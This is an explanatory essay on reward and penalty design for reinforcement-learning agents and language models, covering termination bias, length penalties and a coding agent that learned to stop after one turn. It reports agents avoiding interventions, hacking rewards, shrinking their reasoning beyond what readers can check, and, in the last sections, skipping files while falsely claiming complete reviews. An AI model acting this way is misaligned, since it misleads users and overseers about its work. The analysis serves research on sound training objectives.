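A weight can also be too small. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty objectives for four simulated tasks, and four of these had the right terms with the wrong weights. In a traffic simulation, when the penalty for lane changes was too small, larger networks did worse on the true objective, with a sudden drop at a certain size. Too small a penalty for acceleration did not have this effect. In the video game Riverraid, too small a penalty for jerky movement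 did no harm as networks grew, but the true reward fell when training went on for long enough. These networks were small by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that a weight that worked for one agent needs to be checked again for a more capable one.

Another of their objectives rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

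### When ending early pays

The halted plane gained from every extra moment in the game. If every moment carries a penalty instead, the agent gains by ending the attempt sooner, because it receives no rewards or penalties afterwards, and a total of 0 is better than a negative one. This incentive is called *termination bias*, and it is harmless if completing the task is the only way to end an attempt.

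Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) demonstrated this in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, using a reward that contained no information about the task. They studied agents that learn from demonstrations, where a second network normally scores each action by how much it resembles the demonstrator's. In one experiment, they replaced that score with the same negative number at every step.

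In an empty room where reaching the goal was the only way to end the attempt, the agent reached it every time. In a room with four coloured doors, opening any door ended the attempt, but only the red one counted as success. The agent went to the nearest door, which was red about a quarter of the time during training and 38% of the time in the final test. In a third room, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door first also ended the attempt, and the agent never succeeded. The perfect results in the empty room therefore gave no evidence that the agent had learned what the goal was.

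Jena and colleagues also tried a constant positive reward, which produced the opposite problem. The agent stayed in the room until time ran out, much like the grid robot with a reward above 0, and succeeded in none of the five environments. A learned score that could be positive or negative worked best, with success rates of at least 91% in every environment.

Termination bias can also come from the training code. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests for this bias, each with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the attempt. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the first test, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. Two implementations of a popular imitation-learning algorithm matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second.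 A third implementation showed the reverse pattern, so either test alone would have missed the bias in at least one implementation.

Even a very simple controller can have this problem. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The cost at each step was the squared angle from upright plus a weight times the squared torque. The torque was θ times the angle, and θ was the only number the policy could adjust. The best θ was about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum gently back towards upright. There was also a local optimum near 0, where the motor did nothing and the pendulum hung down. With a larger effort weight, this idle policy scored almost as well as the best one. The researchers compare it to a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground, which they say is an easy result to get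 when the effort cost is too large.

A common remedy is to end the attempt when the pendulum tips too far, so that it can't settle into hanging. This removed the idle policy but created a new local optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum past the limit because ending the attempt stops the costs.

Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest a penalty for ending this way, or a bonus for each step the pendulum stays up. Fu and colleagues' walking robot had such a bonus. The bonus has to be at least as large as the cost of a typical good step, or the agent still does better by ending the episode early. In a task that is supposed to end, a bonus larger than the cost rewards the agent for never finishing.

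In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025), some agents learned to end attempts early to keep their total costs down. The paper explains this with a small example in which every state costs 10 except the goal, which costs nothing. A human demonstrator passes through four states before reaching the goal, for a total cost of 40. One policy passes through six states before reaching it, for a total of 60. Another fails in its third state with a total of 30, so the failed attempt has the lowest cost.

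The paper's remedy is to keep adding cost after a short attempt ends, up to a fixed length. At 10 per state up to the seventh, the failure now costs 70 and the slow success still costs 60. But the human's attempt was short too. If the designer extends the cost of every short attempt this way, the human's also costs 60, and finishing quickly no longer reduces the cost.

An agent can also learn to avoid whatever ends an attempt if continuing would earn it more reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports on agents that train under an expert who can stop them. When the training code treated a stop as the end of the attempt, the agents did everything they could to avoid being stopped, and their success rate collapsed. This happened even with the penalty for an intervention set to zero, because a stopped agent lost all its later rewards. The remedy was to cut the attempt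 short but still count the estimated value of the next state.

### A penalty without a task reward

Besides ending a task early, an agent can avoid a cost by doing nothing. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested this with a 30-billion-parameter language model learning to prove theorems. The model wrote each proof in steps, and a program checked each step. In one version of the training, the model received a penalty for each step that produced an error and no reward for completing the proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. The easiest way to avoid errors was to stop attempting proofs, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*.

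Adding a small credit for progress to the penalty kept one of the three runs from collapsing, and that run reached a perfect score. The other two still collapsed. Three versions without a penalty kept learning in every run. Li and Shi warn that the exact figures are noisy at this scale, so the pattern of which runs collapsed is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

They do not conclude that designers should avoid penalties. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, they trained a smaller model by rewarding success and penalizing destructive commands. Rule violations fell from 3.7 per attempt to 0.7, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The model rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show how a penalty would affect an agent that succeeds more often.

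Li and Shi offer four rules for penalties:

- Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check, and never a mere lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for success as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
- Make sure the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, and that it can't fake it.

An effort cost fits the first rule badly because it penalizes good steps as well as bad ones. In one of their ablations, a cost on every step slowed learning on a chain of file operations, though they think such a cost may help on very long tasks.

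The second rule is harder to follow than it looks. Li and Shi's training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same task reward, so only the penalties determine which ones it reinforces. On that task, the agent is in effect training on the penalty alone, even though the objective includes a reward for success. This is most common early in training and on the hardest tasks.

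### When a harmless cost stops the learning

A penalty can pass the break-even test and still prevent an agent from learning the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an example with an agent that has to find a hidden path across a grid and falls whenever it steps off. The researchers subtracted 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy. Yet success fell to zero for every type of network they tried. The agents moved randomly among squares they already knew were safe until they reached the 128-step limit.

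A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states restored two of the networks to success rates of 55% to 60%, about what they had achieved without the charge. The bonus worked whether it was 2.6 times the charge or 0.3 times. In a second environment, a matching charge caused no collapse, because the agent had nowhere to wait without being charged.

The same difference may explain why a cost per step works well elsewhere. In MountainCar, a standard test, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) gave the car a reward of −1 on every step until it reached the goal. This gave the agent feedback on every step, and finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty. In this task, the car receives the same −1 whether it waits or drives, and it can't stop the penalty by crashing.

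A penalty can also get an idle agent moving. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine in a text-based simulation. Trained without a penalty, it picked up the mug and then kept trying to go to the place where it already was. Of its 50 steps, 31 had no effect, and it never finished. Trained with a penalty of 1/40 that discouraged repeated observations, it finished in eight steps. Because this penalty did not apply to useful steps, it is much closer to Li and Shi's first rule than a penalty on every step would be.

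### A cost that cannot change the best policy

It would be convenient to have a cost that is safe in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards have this property. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

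F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_N, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does. If the final potential is 0, every policy's score shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

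The final potential is easy to overlook, but it has to be 0 wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with an example of two endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and one worth 100 with a potential of 10. The ending worth 0 scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

Designers mostly use potentials to reward progress. *ViStep-RL* (2026) rewards an agent for the change in how much of a task it has completed, so the agent is rewarded only once for each subgoal. If the reward were instead based on the completed share at every step, the agent would keep earning reward for subgoals it had already finished. *ViStep-RL* also penalizes each mistake by the value of an average subgoal. With five subgoals worth 1 in total, the penalty is 0.2. This is a sensible way to set the penalty's size, but the penalty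 is not a difference of potentials, so it is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

A fixed cost per step can be written as a difference of potentials. Suppose every state except an ending has the same potential, K. An ordinary step then adds γK − K, which is −(1 − γ)K. For this to equal a cost of c, K has to be c/(1 − γ). The last step moves from a potential of K to a potential of 0, so it adds −K. A cost of c per step is therefore guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the last step costs

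c/(1 − γ)

With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the cost on the last step is 1, which equals the reward for completing the task. With γ = 0.999, it would be 10. This final cost equals the discounted total of c per step forever, so the agent can't avoid any of the cost by ending the attempt. The padding in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* has much the same effect up to a time limit, if the designer applies it to every attempt.

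This removes termination bias, but it also stops the cost from encouraging the agent to save effort. After discounting, an attempt that ends after 10 steps incurs a cost of about 0.09 over the first nine steps and 0.91 on the last. An attempt that ends after 100 steps incurs about 0.63 over the first 99 and 0.37 on the last. Both total exactly 1, so the cost gives the agent no added reason to finish quickly. A designer who wants to save effort has to accept a cost that can change the best policy.

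A very small cost per step can be harmless when several policies are tied. In Sutton and Barto's maze, for example, it would favour the faster escape. But real agents seldom face exact ties. At a cost of 0.00025 per step, an agent will still give up one percentage point of success if doing so saves more than 40 steps.

### Charging only the bad endings

A designer can keep the large final penalty for quitting and failing but drop it for success. The scores below are for a task worth 1, with a cost of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99.

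| What the agent pays | Quits on step 1 | Fails on step 40 | Succeeds on step 40 | Succeeds on step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 per step | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 per step, but 1 for the last step | −1 | −1 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| 0.01 per step, but 1 for the last step if it quits or fails | −1 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

With the plain cost per step, quitting scores higher than failing, and the agent attempts the task only if its chance of success is above about 48%. This figure is higher than the earlier 40% mostly because of discounting. When every ending carries the large charge, each score is 1 lower than with no cost. When only bad endings carry it, quitting is no better than failing, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Finishing in 20 steps instead of 40 still adds 0.30 to the score, twice as much as with no cost.

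Reaching the time limit must also count as a bad ending. Otherwise, an agent that idles for 100 steps loses only 0.63, less than it would by quitting or failing, so it will idle through any 40-step task where its chance of success is below about 27%. The designer also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, since an agent that fakes success avoids the penalty for failing.

Some recent training methods for language models use related rules. *ESPO* (2026) stops an answer partway when a rule flags it as failing, and gives a single penalty at that point and nothing before it. The paper argues that this avoids the problems of penalizing every step. The method saves computation by cutting off bad answers, without penalizing good ones for their length.

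*Bench2Robust* (2026) penalises length only when an agent completes its task. The first 12 steps carry no penalty, and each further step lowers the score by 0.02 until the score reaches 0.3 at step 47. An agent that doesn't complete the task can get at most 0.3 for partial progress. Completing the task slowly therefore never scores lower than leaving it unfinished, unless the agent keeps repeating the same call, which has a separate penalty. Training can still collapse under an efficiency reward, as it did in *CARE-PO*.

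If all bad endings carry the same penalty, the agent will take 40 steps for a 1% chance of success. When those steps are expensive, the designer may want it to stop early and honestly report that it can't do the task, which requires a slightly lower penalty for that ending. In the example above, reducing the penalty for stopping on the first step from 1 to 0.9 makes the agent decline tasks on which its chance of success is below about 7%.

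## Combining an effort cost with a task reward in language-model training

Language models often write more when training rewards only the answer, and the extra text may not improve the results. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with no penalty for length. On the benchmark MATH500, its average answer grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the same training made answers shorter. In chat, where another model usually does the grading, the grader's bias toward long answers adds to the growth. The average answer from an 8-billion-parameter chat model doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

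Longer answers take more computation and time, and on a phone they also use more memory and battery, as the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes. An agent's attempts can also get longer if it takes more turns, which are rounds of acting and reading the result. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent went from about 36 turns per task to 76 in 50 training steps. Its success rate rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, but the number of attempts that a filter flagged as aimless rose from 23 to 194.

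### Four ways to combine the two terms

Let R be the task reward, ℓ the length in thousands of tokens, and λ the weight. Developers mostly use one of these forms:

- Subtracted: R − λℓ
- Multiplied: R × (1 − λℓ)
- Charged only when correct: R − λℓ for a correct answer, and R otherwise
- Budget: R − λ × (tokens above the budget, in thousands)

A stricter kind of budget cuts the answer off at the limit. The table gives the scores when a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, λ is 0.05 and the budget is 4,000 tokens.

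| Form | Success, 10,000 tokens | Failure, 10,000 tokens | Failure, 500 tokens | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Multiplied | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charged only when correct | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off at the budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an effort penalty is subtracted from the task reward, an empty answer scores highest among failed answers. A model that needs 10,000 tokens for a problem scores better on average by writing nothing unless its chance of success is above 50%, which is an example of termination bias. The budget lowers that threshold to 30%. With multiplication, or a penalty only on correct answers, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Li and colleagues show that these two forms are identical when answers are either right or wrong. They differ when a grader gives partial credit.

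None of the forms that penalize length fully removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a 500-token guess is right 55% of the time and a careful 10,000-token solution is right 95% of the time. With multiplication, the guess scores 0.54 on average and the careful solution 0.48. With the budget, the guess scores 0.55 and the careful solution 0.65, because the first 4,000 tokens carry no penalty.

A token limit reduces accuracy most on hard problems. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and compared it with one that had no limit. The limit reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 86.5% on MATH500 and from 41.0% to 32.5% on the harder AIME 2024.

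### Scoring answers against each other

The scores in the table don't reach the model directly. Many developers now compare several answers to the same question, as Li and Shi did. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The comparison means developers don't need to train a second network to predict how well the model will do on each question, but it also changes the effect of λ.

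Take a question that the model answers correctly four times, at four different lengths, under the subtracted form.

| Tokens | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.9990 | +1.34 |
| 1,200 | 0.880 | 0.9988 | +0.45 |
| 1,400 | 0.860 | 0.9986 | −0.45 |
| 1,600 | 0.840 | 0.9984 | −1.34 |

Making λ a hundred times smaller changes nothing, because length is the only thing that differs between the answers and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. Training pushes the model away from a correct answer of 1,600 tokens just as hard in both cases. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for their own multiplied penalty: if nearly every answer in a group is correct, some correct answers must get a zero or negative advantage, however weak the penalty. (Some training code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation,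 so the effect does fade once λ is extremely small.)

The weight λ matters again when even one answer is wrong. If the fourth answer is wrong and scores 0, then at λ = 0.001 the three correct answers each get about +0.58, almost regardless of length, and the wrong one gets −1.73.

If all four answers are wrong, as in Li and Shi's groups of failed attempts, they differ only in their penalties, and subtracting the penalty gives the shortest wrong answer +1.34. The multiplied and correct-only forms avoid this because every wrong answer scores 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

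A developer can weaken the effect by not dividing by the standard deviation. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that only compares each answer's score with the average of the others. In the example above, this gives the shortest answer an advantage of 0.04 at λ = 0.1 and 0.0004 at λ = 0.001. Li and colleagues keep the division but drop groups in which every answer earns the top reward.

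### A coding agent that stopped after one turn

Chen and colleagues tried to shorten their coding agent's attempts with the multiplied form, and the agent stopped working. EvoTrainer is a system in which one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plans training runs for another, and people approve each launch. The model in training had 4 billion parameters and had to fix bugs in software projects. Its correctness reward was multiplied by

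1 − 0.3 × turns ÷ maximum turns

so an attempt that used every available turn still kept 70% of its reward. Two branches of the experiment used this factor. One gave the correctness reward in steps and the other on a continuous scale. A control branch used the continuous reward without the factor.

| Training step | Stepped reward, with factor | Continuous reward, with factor | Continuous reward, no factor |
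|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 turns, 21.3% solved | 36.5 turns, 24.7% solved | 36.8 turns, 23.5% solved |
| 50 | 7.3 turns, 18.0% | 6.2 turns, 19.2% | 41.2 turns, 27.1% |
| 100 | 3.0 turns, 9.3% | 4.2 turns, 17.7% | 44.3 turns, 26.9% |
| 150 | 1.0 turn, 0.0% | 1.2 turns, 0.5% | 44.2 turns, 29.5% |

At step 350, the control was still solving 26.5% of tasks, in 39 turns on average, so its turn count never climbed to 76 either. Each branch was a single run, and the stepped branch had no control of its own. Still, there were two collapses with the factor and none without it, so the factor seems the most likely cause.

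The correctness reward did not drop to 0 when the agents stopped solving tasks. It fell from 0.537 to 0.495 in the stepped branch and rose from 0.834 to 0.910 in the continuous branch. If failed repairs had earned 0, multiplication should have prevented the agents from learning to quit, because a failed repair in one turn would also have earned 0.

The most likely explanation is that code the agent had not touched already earned partial credit, though this is an inference that Chen and colleagues do not make. The success rate in the table depends on hidden tests that fail before the repair and pass after it, so untouched code passes none of them. If so, the correctness reward must also have counted something else, perhaps other tests that passed all along. EvoTrainer does not define the stepped or the continuous reward for this task precisely enough to settle what it was.

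The logged rewards probably don't include the factor. If they did, the continuous branch should have started about a tenth below its control, but it started slightly above, at 0.834 against 0.821. Multiplying the averages therefore gives an estimate of the full training score. EvoTrainer does not state the maximum number of turns, so the figures below assume 100.

| Training step | Stepped reward: estimated score | Continuous reward: estimated score |
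|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

In the continuous branch, partial credit explains the collapse well. The score kept rising while the share of solved tasks fell to almost nothing. If a complete repair earned 1, a complete repair in 36.5 turns would have scored 0.89, less than the 0.91 for one turn and no repair, so even an agent certain of success would have scored higher by stopping after one turn.

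It explains the stepped branch less well. One turn scored slightly more than the original behaviour but clearly less than the seven-turn behaviour at step 50, so something else must have pushed the agent from seven turns to one. Group comparison could have done so, though this is also an inference. When every attempt at a bug reaches the same step of the reward, only the number of turns differs, and dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny difference in score into a full-strength push towards fewer turns.

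A developer can easily guard against the first problem by running the grader on the untouched code before training. If the grader returns 0.9, the developer can subtract 0.9 from the task reward before applying the factor, so that leaving the code unchanged earns zero reward.

### Failed length penalties and their repairs

Peng and colleagues report a milder failure in mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on competition problems, then tested it on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AIME 2025). The plain penalty was linear in length and, as they define it, applied only to correct answers.

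| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Plain penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Repaired penalty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The plain penalty cut tokens by 78% on the easy problems but only 9% on the hard ones, where the most tokens could have been saved. Accuracy on the easy problems also fell by nine percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the plain penalty used GRPO and the methods in the other two rows did not.

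Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to two faults, the first being that wrong answers, which score 0, lower the group average. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the calculation in effect compares a correct answer's length with a quarter of the average correct length, so even an answer of ordinary length is treated as too long. But their derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With that division, the penalty cancels out when the correct answers are equally long, so the fault has an effect only when their lengths differ.

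The second fault is that a fixed λ does not adjust for difficulty. Peng and colleagues expect it to penalize hard problems too much and easy ones too little. Their results show the opposite for easy problems, where the plain penalty compressed responses far too much. The all-correct groups in the earlier example fit this result better than the expectation, since they occur mostly on easy questions.

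Their fix compares lengths only among the correct answers to a question and multiplies the penalty by the share of answers that are correct. If 2 of 8 are correct, the penalty is at a quarter of full strength. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model trained this way used 19% fewer tokens than one trained without a penalty, and its accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 68.1%. On a second model, already trained with reinforcement learning, the method reduced token use by 26%, and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%.

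Li and colleagues found the same uneven loss of accuracy in a method by Arora and Zanette, which penalises correct answers according to how many standard deviations their length is from the group's average. On easy questions a trained model writes answers of nearly equal length, so the standard deviation shrinks and a few extra tokens count as a large excess. On MATH500, accuracy was 60.5% with λ = 0.2, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. Cutting λ to 0.01 raised it only to 76.0%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 barely changed at either setting.

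For their own method, Li and colleagues multiply the task reward by

1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group)

With α = 0.33, the value they used for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer half that length keeps 86%, and an answer twice that length keeps 60%. Dividing by the average length avoids the blow-up because the average does not shrink towards zero as the model becomes more consistent. They chose α in a short trial at the start of training, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never got a negative advantage.

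On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens under ordinary GRPO. On MATH500, it used 1,764 tokens instead of 5,006 and scored two points higher. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it used about a third fewer tokens but was slightly less accurate, at 41.6% against 42.4%. The subtracted form quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward at every λ tested.

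Multiplying the task reward by an effort factor worked in the mathematics training because a wrong answer earned 0, so no factor could make it attractive. The same method failed in EvoTrainer, where failure earned a nonzero reward. Multiplication protects the task only if an agent that has done nothing earns a task reward close to zero.

### Repairing a penalty in stages

The RecGPT-Mobile team compared several repairs in one experiment. Their model reads a shopper's recent activity, reasons briefly and predicts the shopper's next search. They trained every version from the same starting model for the same length of time. A separate language model helped grade the predicted searches. In the table, each version below the subtracted penalty adds to or replaces part of the version above it.

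| Reward | Quality | Outputs with visible reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Subtracted length penalty | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only above a fixed budget, and only for good answers | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 97.0% | 24 |
| Weight that adjusts during training | 75.7% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Multiplied penalty that cannot reverse clear quality differences | 78.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

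The subtracted penalty seemed to work at first. Partway through training, quality was 72.8% with a median of only 6 reasoning tokens, but then the model stopped reasoning and quality fell. Its searches still scored higher for expression than those of the quality-only version (0.806 against 0.764), so grading mainly for fluency would have missed the failure. Their score for being grounded in the shopper's behaviour was about half as high (0.388 against 0.762).

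The largest recovery came from combining the quality threshold with the budget. Shortening an answer then increased its reward only if the answer was good, and only until it reached the budget. The team based later budgets on the model's own good answers to the same input, so ambiguous cases could keep more reasoning than obvious ones. The team did not apply the length penalty to groups with fewer than two good answers of different lengths.

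In the final version, the reward was the quality score multiplied by e^(−λ × excess), where the excess is the number of tokens over budget divided by the budget. If λ = 0.5 and the model uses 30 tokens of reasoning on a budget of 20, the answer keeps 78% of its score. This version had the best quality and the shortest reasoning, but it introduced the multiplied form and the protection of quality rankings together, so we can't separate their effects. The team also graded the final results with the evaluator used in training, so the ranking of the versions is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

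### Penalties that helped

Training without an effort penalty can produce wasteful behaviour. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. When the reward measured only how well the answer overlapped with the correct one, the agent sent many near-identical searches without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed by about step 600.

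Verma's first fix added four terms to the reward: a bonus for answers supported by the search results, and penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed ones. All four applied whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000 the agent was making about one search per question, having dropped some searches it needed along with the excess ones. Its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

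The second fix made all four terms depend on correctness. With F as the overlap score, from 0 to 1, the reward became

F + F × σ(F) × (bonus − penalties)

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 at F = 0 to 0.73 at F = 1. A completely wrong answer gets 0 whatever else the agent did. A half-right answer gets 31% of the extra terms, and a fully right one gets 73%. With this reward, the agent improved without trading away accuracy. Verma also warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the extra terms vanish and can't teach the agent anything.

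This is good evidence that a successful objective can include a search penalty, but it does not show how much the penalty contributed. Verma started a run that removed only the penalty for the number of searches, but paused it after about 250 steps. The bonus for supported answers and the penalty for repetition may explain much of the success.

The benefit is easier to isolate in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, the study of the mug-cooling agent, because it compared agents with and without the penalty for repeated observations, using the same starting model, settings and training games. Across 128 test episodes in familiar rooms, the agent with the penalty succeeded 57.8% of the time and the one without it 39.1%. In unfamiliar rooms the rates were 52.3% and 34.4%. There was only one run of each agent.

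The average episode in familiar rooms also got shorter, from 37.9 steps to 31.0, even though the objective did not penalize the number of steps. An agent that stands still in this environment keeps receiving the same observation, so idling is one of the most heavily penalized things it can do.

Lowering the penalty's weight from one fortieth of the success reward to one hundredth removed the benefit, and raising it to one tenth destabilised training. The agent had 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might loop less to begin with and so gain less from the penalty.

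### Effects on visible reasoning

People who use or supervise a language model sometimes read its reasoning to check how it reached an answer, but a length penalty can remove the parts they need. Li and colleagues describe a model trained with Arora and Zanette's method that was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. The model wrote a single garbled line of trigonometry and answered −2i. The correct answer is −2 + 7i, and a reader has almost no way to tell from that line where the model went wrong. Li and colleagues advise developers in safety-critical fields to watch for reasoning that training has made too short to verify.

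However, shorter reasoning is not always worse. RecGPT-Mobile tested a model on the same task with no reasoning, with a short statement of the evidence in the shopper's behaviour, and with a full five-stage explanation. The match between the predicted search and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.228 with no reasoning, 0.315 with the short statement and 0.310 with the full explanation. Deleting the evidence stage from the full explanation lowered the score more than deleting any other stage. Most of the remaining text could be removed without harming the prediction.

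A good prediction doesn't guarantee that the remaining text is informative, though. At one point in the run with the subtracted penalty, the model's visible reasoning had shrunk to a single token that marked where the answer should begin. A person reading it would have learned nothing about why the model chose that search. Deleting the token lowered quality by 11 percentage points, but replacing it with a token shuffled in from elsewhere changed quality by only 0.23 points, which suggests that the token did not contain the model's reasoning.

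## When skipping, faking or passing on the work is cheapest

Several of these methods penalise effort only on successful attempts, which works if the grader can recognise success. But many graders see only the agent's final report, so they may give the same reward to an agent that did the work and to one that wrote a convincing account of work it skipped. Any effort penalty then favours whichever approach takes less effort. Limiting the penalty to successful attempts doesn't help, because the false account counts as a success.

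Suppose an agent earns 1 for reviewing 50 files and pays 0.01 for each file it reads. Reading all 50 scores 0.5. Reading 10 and reporting all 50 scores 0.9, which saves 0.4. If discovery costs the agent 1, skipping pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 40%. In general, skipping pays when

chance of discovery × loss on discovery < cost of the skipped work

Doubling the effort penalty per file raises the threshold to 80%. With no effort penalty, any chance of discovery makes the full review better. If there is also no chance of discovery, the two behaviours score the same, so the score gives the agent no reason to read the files.

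The agent can also read 10 files and report that it read only 10. If the grader gives credit in proportion to the files read, the agent earns 0.2, or 0.1 after the effort penalty.

| What the agent does | Score at a 20% chance of discovery | Score at a 60% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 50 files and reports 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reads 10 files and reports 50 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reads 10 files and reports 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

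At a 60% chance of discovery, the best policy is to read every file. But an agent that has run out of time after 10 files can no longer do so, and it scores higher by lying than by admitting that it didn't finish unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. A grader can therefore encourage thorough work without encouraging honesty about unfinished work.

Random checks can remove this incentive with little extra work. Suppose the grader picks one of the 50 files at random and checks the log of tool calls to see whether the agent opened it. Skipping a file saves the agent 0.01 but raises its chance of being caught by two percentage points, which lowers its expected reward by 0.02. Skipping therefore no longer raises the expected reward if the grader makes this check on at least half of all attempts. The check depends on an accurate log, though, and an agent would pass if it opened every file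 but read only one line of each.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents very similar work: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, or reviewing code in one of three settings. The files for each task fitted into every model's context window, so a lack of space can't explain unread files. The researchers planted one to four defects in each task and asked the agents to describe how they had scoped their review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

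The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. A language model then compared each final report with the list of touched files.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
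| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs and gave misleading reports on 80.4% of those runs. When they falsely claimed a complete review, they missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate they did when they touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

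The runs that left the review incomplete and disclosed it missed the most defects, though many of these runs were proof reviews, where defects were harder to find. A user who reads that a review is partial at least knows to look further.

Models misreported incomplete reviews in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs but never simply left the gap unmentioned. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

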